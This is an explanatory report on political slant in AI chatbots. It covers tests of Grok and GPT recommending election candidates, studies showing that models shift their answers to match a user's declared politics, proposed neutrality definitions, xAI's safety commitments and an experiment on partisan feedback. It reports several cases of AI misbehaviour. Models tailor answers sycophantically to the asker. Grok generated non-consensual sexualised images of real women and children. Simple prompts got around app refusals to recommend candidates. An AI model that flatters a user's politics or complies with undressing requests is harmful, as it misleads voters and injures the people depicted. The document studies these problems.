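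These percentages leave out refusals, but the split is still very large when refusals are included. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts for the main sample of 479 races. Convovo asked both models about each race three times. Of Grok's 1,437 answers, 375 were refusals and 952 (66 percent) named a Republican. Of GPT's 1,437, 313 were refusals and 1,082 (75 percent) named a Democrat.

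Local politics made little difference to which candidate the models recommended. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. But Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat if the Republican was involved in a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

The two models also used different sources. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results behind 39 percent of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared behind 23 percent. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to look up candidates' views on healthcare and abortion, while Grok looked up immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for reasons to support a choice they already leaned towards.

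To check this, Parikh turned off web search and gave the models the candidates' names in 30 of the races. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24. Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. When Convovo repeated this with all 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 of them and GPT in only 43. GPT's preference therefore seems to come from its training and Grok's from its searches. However, Convovo removed the search and supplied the names at the same time, so either change could have affected the results. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 *tokens* (words or parts of words) of extra text that Parikh could neither see nor remove, and that might have contained instructions about where to search.

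The sources available to AI models can affect their voting advice in other countries too. During Japan's election in February 2026, five AI models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), attributes the recommendations to the sources the models could access.

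### Does the test reflect ChatGPT?

OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested a developer interface, with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell users how to vote. Convovo had also found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer its question.

A study of real accounts supports OpenAI on this point. In the last days before the midterms, Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each installed a browser extension that put election questions to ChatGPT through the user's own account. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate outright, according to Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Those requests were more ordinary than Convovo's; a user might say they cared most about the cost of living and ask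 whom to support, without forbidding the model to hedge.

But OpenAI's defence covers only its own app. Other companies build products on the developer interface and may not add the same restraints. Gab, for example, offers GPT models in the same app as Arya. Parikh also got recommendations from the consumer apps by using simple prompts designed to get around their refusals, and those recommendations largely matched his earlier results.

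### How Grok can be balanced, left-leaning and Republican

Grok's results look contradictory until one compares what each tester asked it to do.

| Test | Version of Grok | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, summer 2025 | Models released by late summer | Slant as readers saw it | Most left-slanted of the major models |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Grok 4 | Equal help for opposing requests | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
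| Washington Post, June 2026 | Grok 4.3 | Arguments in a 30-word answer | Left-leaning only in 40% of answers |
| Convovo, October 2026 | Grok 4.7 with web search | Candidate named under pressure | Republican in 92% of answers that named a major-party candidate |

One model could produce all these results without changing its politics. Suppose three people ask it about taxing the wealthy. The first asks for an essay on each side for a school debate and gets two good ones. The second asks for a short opinion, and the model answers that the rich should pay more, a view found in much of its training text. The third asks which Senate candidate to choose, and the model searches the web, finds a conservative voter guide and names the Republican. Anthropic would call this model even-handed, the Post would mark it as left-leaning, and Convovo would count it as a vote for the Republicans.

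Grok's politics may also have changed between tests, since the tests used different versions and xAI has often adjusted the model's politics. But test conditions can dramatically change the result even for the same model. Grok 4.7 went from naming Republicans to refusing almost every request when Convovo turned off its search and listed the candidates.

Grok's slant also varies by subject. The Decoder notes that in the Post's test, Grok took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's own views, but leaned left on many other topics. Someone who mostly asks about one or two issues may see a slant very different from Grok's average.

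### Models that adjust to the person asking

All these testers treat slant as a property of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel, of the University of Amsterdam, suspected that it also depends on who appears to be asking. A sycophantic model may infer a stranger's politics and answer accordingly.

In April 2026, researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, but not Grok. They mainly used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed the most. For each question, they measured whether the model's answer was closer to those of real Democrats or Republicans. Suppose a question has three answers in order, and 70 percent of Democrats chose the first, 20 percent the second and 10 percent the third, while Republicans did the reverse. A model that picks the first answer is on average 0.4 steps from a Democrat and 1.6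 from a Republican, so it counts as closer to the Democrats.

With no information about the asker, the six models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the range fell to 14 to 43 percent, which put every model on the Republican side. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the range rose only to 85 to 93 percent. By the researchers' measure of distance, the models moved about eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive.

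Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assumed they were talking to someone on the left. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models described a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time. In another check, the models answered 75 percent of the time that a person who gave no identity wanted to hear the Democratic answer, compared with 87 percent for a declared progressive and 19 percent for a declared conservative.

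The researchers' own results weaken this explanation. They also had the asker pose as a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" or a retiree. The student persona made no difference, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. So the models still leaned left when they had no reason to think a professor was asking. Guesses about the asker may explain part of the default lean, but probably not most of it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real. They doubt anyone can write a truly neutral prompt, and they don't claim the lean would vanish under one.

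The models may also have treated the sentence about being a conservative Republican as a request for conservative answers. The researchers agree that this probably contributed but don't think it explains everything.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports similar behaviour, with the strongest effects when users state their ideology outright. It concludes that no fixed set of questions can measure a model's political stance. Two models with the same score on a standard test may behave very differently with real users, because one defers to them more easily.

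A chatbot that gives people answers that suit their politics could divide the public even if nobody buys a politically branded model. The Princeton study suggests that ChatGPT tailors its answers this way only slightly. Participants put each question to ChatGPT twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, and their tone and sources did not change substantially.

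In one of the exceptions, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an evenly balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with it on. The results are preliminary and cover only a few days, but they suggest that declaring party loyalty just before a question affects a model's answer far more than what the model has picked up from months of ordinary conversation.

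### Neutrality as approval from both sides

Stray and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, propose defining a neutral answer to a disputed question of values as one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. This definition doesn't require anyone to find the political centre.

To apply the definition, researchers first record how much each side approves of each possible answer. They discard any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form the *Pareto frontier*. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier where approval from the two sides is closest to equal. Equal approval alone isn't enough, because both sides could hate an answer equally.

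*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2025), an earlier version of the idea, explains why the test shouldn't be whether a chatbot changes people's minds. If one side has better facts and arguments, those should persuade people. A chatbot that could never change anyone's mind would have to avoid repeating good arguments.

The researchers tested the definition on 20 American controversies, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took ten questions on each from Reddit, some calm and some angry, and collected five models' normal answers. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a *balanced* answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written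 it. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over all 20 issues.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, normal | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, normal | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
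| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60 percent of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15 percent. Each side approved of it less than of an answer that simply agreed with them, but the difference averaged under 10 percent. The difference was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent, apparently because many disliked seeing the other side's case at all. A participant who opposed school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin."

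Grok pleased both sides almost equally, but neither side very much, and it reached the frontier on only 5 percent of the issues. Its average was near-perfect despite large swings between issues. Conservatives liked its answers more on deportation and transgender athletes, and liberals liked them more on abortion and affirmative action. Averaging the scores can make a model look balanced when it is partisan in opposite directions on different subjects.

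GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between the two sides when it answered normally, but it also wrote the balanced answers that satisfied both. OpenAI could therefore probably close much of the gap by giving the model better instructions, without retraining it.

The definition is limited because people can approve of a false answer. The researchers therefore restricted the study to questions of values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect answers that have to satisfy opponents to also tend to be accurate, but they haven't tested this. People can also disagree politically about which questions are about values.

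Hiding the models' names was sensible for judging the answers, but real users know which chatbot they are using. A conservative who approved of a balanced answer in the survey might distrust the same words from ChatGPT. The study shows that both sides can accept the same answer when they don't know its source, but not whether they would still accept it if they knew which company's model wrote it.

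Stray and colleagues think one AI source that everyone trusts is better than several that opposing groups trust separately, which puts them closer to Greenblatt than to Hall. They consider it an essential public good to have some widely used models that both sides trust. They don't want every model to be neutral, though, and accept that some people have good reasons to build AI for advocacy.

### Why there is no common standard

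Developers, regulators and researchers don't appear to have agreed on a common measure of political slant. Anthropic released its test hoping others would use it, and said it wanted to work with the industry on a shared standard. OpenAI also said it hoped for "shared definitions". But each company had built its own test, and by May 2026 Stray and colleagues were proposing another definition. The federal neutrality requirement doesn't establish a common measure either, since agencies that want evidence of neutrality can ask for the results of a vendor's own tests.

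The work of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall comes closest to a shared basis for these tests. The Post reused their questions, and Stray and colleagues drew on their list of topics. But the Post asked for shorter answers and had a reporter score them, while Stray and colleagues measured approval, so even these results aren't directly comparable.

One obstacle is that people want different things from a neutral model. Brookings notes that no definition of neutrality is widely accepted, and the choice of definition changes the rankings. Llama 4 Maverick came last by a wide margin on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but on the Political Compass Test it was the closest to the centre of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested. Gemini models scored best on the Post's and Anthropic's tests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for furthest left on the Political Compass.

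Developers also have little reason to adopt a test that makes them look bad. OpenAI's models come close to objectivity on OpenAI's own test, but the Post found them the most left-leaning of the models it compared, and so did Stray and colleagues. Similarly, xAI could cite Anthropic's favorable result for Grok and ignore Convovo's less favorable one.

Outside testers can cheaply send thousands of questions through a developer interface, but companies can object that the results don't reflect their apps. To test the apps themselves, the Princeton researchers needed 160 volunteers and a custom browser extension. Results also go out of date quickly. The Post tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and by October Convovo was testing GPT-6.1.

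Testers could still agree on some procedures without agreeing on what neutrality means. Törnberg and Schimmel want every audit to report how a model's answers change with the asker's identity. Hall wants independent organisations to help set shared benchmarks and verify what developers report about their models. Both would make results easier to compare without requiring anyone to decide where the political centre is.

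When models are tested for dangerous abilities, people may argue about how much risk is acceptable, but a tester can usually check whether a model broke into a computer, and the answer doesn't depend on the tester's party. As Hall says, contested political questions have no such ground truth. Developers could therefore keep disagreeing about slant for years while still accepting the same tests for hacking.

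## Grok's developer and the industry's common safety commitments

xAI is the obvious company on which to test whether partisan branding weakens safety practice, because no other developer of leading models has such a clear political brand. If the brand matters, xAI should keep fewer of the industry's shared commitments than its rivals do. It does keep fewer than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But it keeps more than several companies that nobody chooses for their politics, so the brand is at best a partial explanation.

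### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises about powerful AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they agreed to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, set limits for the most severe threats, and not release a system whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists xAI, then 14 months old, among the signatories, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

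Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, shows that at least eleven developers have published one. xAI (2025) produced only a draft, dated 10 February, the day the summit opened. The draft covered future models "not currently in development", so it exempted Grok 3, which came out that month. xAI promised a new version within three months but took six months to publish it.

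xAI (2025) released a framework on 20 August covering two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control (people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model). For loss of control, xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control. The threshold was also very generous, since a model could lie 49 percent of the time and pass.

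xAI has since rewritten the framework at least twice. xAI (2025) dated one version 31 December, the day before a California law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks took effect. The next version, which xAI (2026) dated 30 June, covers four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- hacking
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation of people

Although xAI advertises against its rivals' guardrails, it now sorts severe risks under the same four headings as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. xAI says it took the headings from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and OpenAI's document also follows the code's vocabulary closely.

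As written, the June framework is also stricter. xAI says it evaluates models before wider release and will proceed only if it judges their risks acceptable. It trains Grok to refuse harmful requests, repeats the refusal policy in the system prompt, and runs filters on questions about weapons of mass destruction. The section on loss of control no longer mentions MASK or the one-in-two limit, and gives no other number in their place. The decision to release rests on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which leaves xAI a lot of discretion.

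### Grok 4 and the missing model card

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no model card, so outsiders couldn't tell how the company had tested its most capable model for dangerous abilities. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this reckless, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run such tests, but xAI had not published the results.

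Marks and Barak worked for xAI's competitors, which had imperfect records of their own. Earlier that year, Google had published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model became available, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. But Grok 4 was xAI's flagship, and the company had never published a model card for any version of Grok. It published its first in August, about six weeks after Grok 4's release and around the same time as the framework.

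xAI was quicker with Grok 4.1, whose card is dated 17 November, the day the company announced the model. The card is thin, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. It has no results on whether Grok could speed up AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely test for this because it bears on how fast AI might escape human control. But xAI did disclose that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and more sycophantic than its predecessor. A company that published cards only for show would probably have left that out.

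### One chapter of the European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright terms went too far. This is close to the opposite of what the branding theory predicts. The safety chapter contains the most demanding rules on severe risk, and xAI accepted it while rejecting the chapters on documentation and copyright. Those two chapters are awkward for any company that trains on large amounts of other people's text, whatever its politics.

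Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta doesn't market its AI as conservative or liberal, yet it did worse than xAI on this commitment.

Signing the safety chapter does not prove that xAI follows it. The chapter requires independent outside evaluators to assess a model, unless the developer can show that the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or can't find a suitable evaluator. The Index found no outside evaluator named in Grok 4.1's model card. xAI may have relied on one of the exceptions, or had outside evaluators test the model without disclosing it.

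### Five developers compared

The table draws mainly on the Index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The row on US government testing comes from official announcements and news reports.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Published | Published |
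| Model reviewed | Grok 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| Model card or similar report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Safety chapter only | Signed | Signed | Signed | Declined |
| Outside testers named for that model | None | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research and others | UK government institute | Apollo Research and others | Apollo Research and others |
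| US government testing agreement | May 2026 | August 2024 | August 2024 | May 2026 | None by late June 2026 |
| Overall grade | F (0.65) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

xAI has made most of the same promises as its rivals, and the difference lies in how much it does to carry them out. The reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also said that nothing in its framework connected a breached limit to a decision about release. The June framework answers that last complaint, at least in writing, but came out after the Index had stopped collecting evidence.

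A smaller example is xAI's *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders to report flaws. It pays up to $20,000 for conventional security holes but excludes problems with the model's behaviour. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal *jailbreak*, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that got past its biological safeguards.

The grades should be read with some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and its reviewers care a great deal about the risk of human extinction, on which no company scored above D+. The reviewers also relied mostly on public evidence, and xAI, for the first time since the Index began, didn't answer the institute's survey. Some of its low score may therefore reflect secrecy rather than bad practice. Hostility to Musk is an unlikely explanation, since he gave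 the institute $10 million in 2015.

Since the previous edition, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta published a more detailed framework and had several outside firms test Muse Spark. xAI was toning down its marketing in 2026. If the brand were driving xAI's safety practices, its grade should have improved as the marketing softened, though those practices may take longer to change than the marketing.

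### Weak compliance without a partisan brand

Mistral, a French company, came last in the Index with a score of 0.33. It signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code but had published no safety framework by June 2026. China's Z.ai had also signed in Seoul without publishing one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had neither signed nor published a framework. Unlike Mistral and Z.ai, xAI kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework. It also scored higher than two companies with no American political brand.

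All four companies are known for open models (also called *open-weight* models). Testing before release arguably matters more for these, because the developer can't withdraw them afterwards. The Index found no outside tests before release for any of the four. Chinese law gives the Chinese companies, though not Mistral, some duties that American firms don't have, such as reporting illegal content to the authorities, so their published frameworks may understate what they do.

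None of the nine companies, even the strongest, ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people carry out part of a dangerous task with and without the AI's help. No company had independent experts check its safety evaluations either. Because every developer skipped these precautions, xAI's failure to take them is not evidence that politics affected its approach to safety.

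### The sexualised images

The most serious harm attributed to Grok came from its image tools. In late December 2025, people on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok often complied and posted the altered pictures publicly, usually without the women's consent. Some of the pictures showed children. X had just made it easier to edit other people's images with Grok. The safeguards also allowed near-nudity that would have been unremarkable in a drawing but was abusive in a picture of a real person.

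The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these numbers from a sample of 20,000 images, and it has a history of conflict with Musk, whose company X sued it in 2023. But even a tenth of the estimated total would be about 300,000 images.

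Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own two weeks later. In the United States, the response was bipartisan. California's Democratic attorney general began an investigation, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, and the Senate passed, without objection, a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made them.

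Musk treated some of the criticism as political and accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. People make the same argument in the dispute over chatbots' opinions, but it was much weaker here because the complaint was about images Grok had made of particular people, and the images of children were potentially criminal. Conservatives who dislike "woke" guardrails had no reason to defend these images, and many are especially strict about pornography.

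xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but also made the ability part of a paid product. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Reporters who tested Grok in the following weeks could still get some sexualised pictures. Reviewers for the Index later cited the "mass generation of CSAM" (child sexual abuse material) and gave xAI an F for current harms.

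Other companies have records of serious harm too. The reviewers criticised Meta over child safety, citing a $375 million jury finding and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. They also criticised OpenAI over a lawsuit that links ChatGPT to a teenager's suicide. These cases make it harder to blame political branding for harm to children.

Neither the four risk areas in xAI's latest framework nor the risk tiers in OpenAI's cover sexual images. The companies designed these documents for catastrophes, so a developer could follow its framework and still release a tool that undresses people in photos. Such images severely harm individuals, which sets them apart from the offensive opinions that critics of "woke" AI want models to express. The voluntary norms had left such images largely to each company's judgment.

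The EU responded by banning "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU added the ban through an amendment that also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some of them until August 2028. European lawmakers agreed to the ban even while they were easing the rules for AI developers in general.

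### One American tester for rival companies

Government testing should be the hardest shared safety norm for a partisan market to break, because one tester can hold every developer to the same standard. In the United States, that tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute.

In an opinion piece published by Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) interpreted the US AI Safety Institute's first renaming, in 2025, as a move from safety to "secure innovation" and found the commerce secretary's language somewhat contradictory. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the Commerce Department wanted the centre to find vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems and to be the industry's main contact in government. SSTI lists voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers among the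 centre's duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's purpose under its current name as "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial SI systems".

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings.

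By the time xAI and Google joined in May 2026, the centre had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Anthropic therefore still had an agreement, although the Pentagon had declared it a supply chain risk two months earlier. Meta was the company still without one, and Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was pressing it to submit its models.

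The same government unit has agreements to test both the company conservatives like best and the one the administration likes least. This is good evidence that politics has not yet divided evaluators along partisan lines. But the agreements don't guarantee equal treatment, and the public can't check for it because the unit has stopped publishing its research.

The centre's independence is also shrinking. In about April 2026, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run it, according to the report that Reuters summarised in October. The three officials due to move to the White House were to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Closer White House control may improve coordination, but it would also make it harder to rule out that the centre had tested Grok leniently or Claude harshly.

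The government has already used its power over individual models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after its release, citing national security. The danger of the model explains this order at least as well as a political grudge does. The Future of Life Institute says that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, and both companies' models were among the most capable in the world.

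### Why xAI lags

xAI started late, more than seven years after OpenAI, and building a safety team takes time. Yet Anthropic published its first safety framework about two and a half years after its founding, and xAI took about the same time to finish its own. Anthropic had few models to copy, whereas by 2025 xAI could have borrowed from half a dozen published frameworks. Late entry may excuse the thin tests for Grok 4, but it is a weaker excuse in 2026.

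Haste is a good explanation for why Grok 4 launched without a model card. xAI released the model only five months after Grok 3, while trying to catch up with companies that had a long head start, and published the card afterwards. But haste doesn't explain why the bug bounty excludes the model's behaviour, since that rule would take little time to change.

Cost is an even less convincing motive. A few $25,000 prizes are trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. Outside testing can delay a launch, and the delay may cost more than the testers' fees, but a developer that avoids testing for that reason is really trying to launch sooner.

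Musk's preferences are harder to assess because they conflict. He called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, and in 2026 he told jurors in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it "could kill us all". Based on those warnings, one would expect xAI to be unusually cautious. But he also dislikes restrictions on speech and likes provocative products, and xAI had sold a "spicy" setting for its image generator months before the scandal. His preferences are much more consistent with the image tools than with the gaps in tests for dangerous capabilities.

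Those tastes overlap with the brand, so the two are hard to separate. A company that has promised customers fewer restrictions may hesitate to restrict its image generator until the damage is obvious. But the same company has committed to blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and by September 2026 it was advertising how well Grok did so. The brand seems to matter most for safeguards that ordinary users notice and could see as prudishness or censorship. Only one leading developer is in this position, so comparing developers can't settle how much the brand matters.

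xAI's rivals have weakened their commitments as well. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to dangerous limits, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements if a rival takes fewer precautions, and Anthropic has replaced its promise of a unilateral pause with a weaker one to consider pausing. Under such terms a careless developer can lower everyone's standards simply by being a serious competitor, and xAI would have that effect even if Grok had no politics at all.

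## An experiment on whether partisan audiences pull models apart

xAI changed Grok's politics on purpose. The spiral that Törnberg and colleagues described in September 2026, in which partisan audiences pull models apart through their feedback, needs no such plan. They call it the *centrifugal alignment spiral*, and they tested parts of it.

The spiral requires three steps. First, people's politics must affect which model they choose. Second, feedback from a politically lopsided audience must change how a model behaves, including on questions nobody rated. Third, the changes must be noticeable enough to affect which model people choose next. Any of these steps could fail. Users may care more about price or quality than politics, conflicting ratings may cancel out, and developers may correct for a skewed audience. The researchers have experimental evidence for the first two steps and a simulation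 of what would follow if all three occurred.

### Partisans choose different models

The evidence on choice comes from a companion experiment by Michael Heseltine and four colleagues, all of whom also worked on the September paper. They asked 1,884 Americans to evaluate answers from four AI systems and then choose one for a task that paid for accuracy. Some participants saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. The researchers also varied whether political or general-knowledge questions came first.

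Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in the later one, which paid participants for accuracy. If people had been choosing between two models, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats picked the more conservative one, so each model would still have had a mixed audience.

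Participants were also loyal, with about 71 percent returning to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four. The figures that Törnberg and colleagues use in their simulation imply a return rate of about 77 percent among people who saw brand names and 65 percent among those who didn't. Seeing brand names strengthened the habit, but most of it didn't depend on them. Returning to a model isn't necessarily political, since people may have liked its answers.

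Sorting was stronger in an experiment that made the chatbots' politics obvious. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, let 293 Americans choose between two chatbots for checking news headlines. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 but had opposite political instructions and different news sources. The menu listed outlets such as The Guardian and MSNBC for the left-leaning chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three-quarters of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

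The menu made each chatbot's politics almost explicit, which a gradual drift in a model's answers would not do. Even so, more than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot that cited liberal media. If that pattern held in a market with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, about 85 percent of the partisans using the right-leaning chatbot would be conservative, but only 71 percent of those using the left-leaning one would be liberal.

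### Training two copies on opposite audiences

To test whether an audience can change a model, Törnberg and colleagues started with three models that anyone can download: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They made two copies of each, then trained one on feedback from a mostly Democratic audience and the other on feedback from a mostly Republican one.

Simulated users gave this feedback. The researchers took 500 questions from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew surveys that records how Democrats and Republicans answered, choosing those on which the parties differed most. The original model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and 50 simulated users then gave their preferences. Each user in the Democratic audience had a 90 percent chance of being a Democrat and a 10 percent chance of being a Republican. These chances were reversed for the Republican audience.

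A simulated Democrat preferred the answer option most popular among real Democrats and rejected the least popular one. Simulated Republicans did the same based on the options' popularity among real Republicans. The researchers then trained each copy on its audience's preferences with a common method called *direct preference optimization*.

Finally, they asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also disagreed strongly, without saying anything about who was asking. They repeated the whole procedure five times per model. On average, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9 percent of the questions for Qwen, 20.6 percent for GPT-OSS, and 12.1 percent for Mistral.

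Two copies can disagree in ways that aren't political, so the researchers also gave each answer a score equal to the share of Democrats who chose it minus the share of Republicans who did. An answer chosen by 60 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans would score 0.30. In all five runs of all three models, the copy with the Democratic audience scored higher on average. If the audience had no effect, the chance of this happening in all five runs of a given model would be about 1 in 32.

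The effect also spread to subjects that the simulated users had never rated. In another test, the researchers removed all the questions on one subject, such as economic policy, from the training and then asked the copies only about that subject. The copies of Qwen still differed on 39.8 percent of questions, or 33.7 percent when the researchers worded their instructions differently. The results for the other models were more mixed. Mistral's copies split along party lines mainly on economics and welfare, and the differences between GPT-OSS's copies often had no consistent political direction. Some of these tests were small, and the one on foreign policy had only eight questions.

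### How far the result reaches

The researchers chose strong conditions so that any effect would be easy to see. A 90/10 audience corresponds to an 80-point gap between the parties, four times the largest gap in the companion experiment. The simulated users were also unusually uniform, because every Democrat wanted the most popular Democratic answer. Real Democrats disagree, and their conflicting ratings would partly cancel out.

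The copies differed much less after weaker training. When the researchers trained on the data once instead of twice, at a third of the learning rate, the copies differed on only 3.1 percent of questions for Qwen and 3.8 percent for Mistral. Commercial developers train much larger models on many goals at once, and most of their feedback concerns subjects such as coding or homework. No one outside the companies knows how strongly political feedback affects a model in that mixture.

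Some of the differences between copies may also be due to chance in training. The researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience to measure how much they would differ by chance alone. The consistent party order is therefore better evidence than the percentages.

The test measured answers to opinion surveys and included no dangerous requests, but Qwen's shift on subjects its audience never rated is a reason to check its responses to such requests too. Researchers could give the same paired copies a standard set of harmful requests and compare how often they refuse. This would test the link to safety norms far more directly than another opinion survey.

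### Pooling the feedback

If the problem is that each model learns only from its own users, mixing the audiences is an obvious remedy. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with a smaller Qwen model, running each version of the test once.

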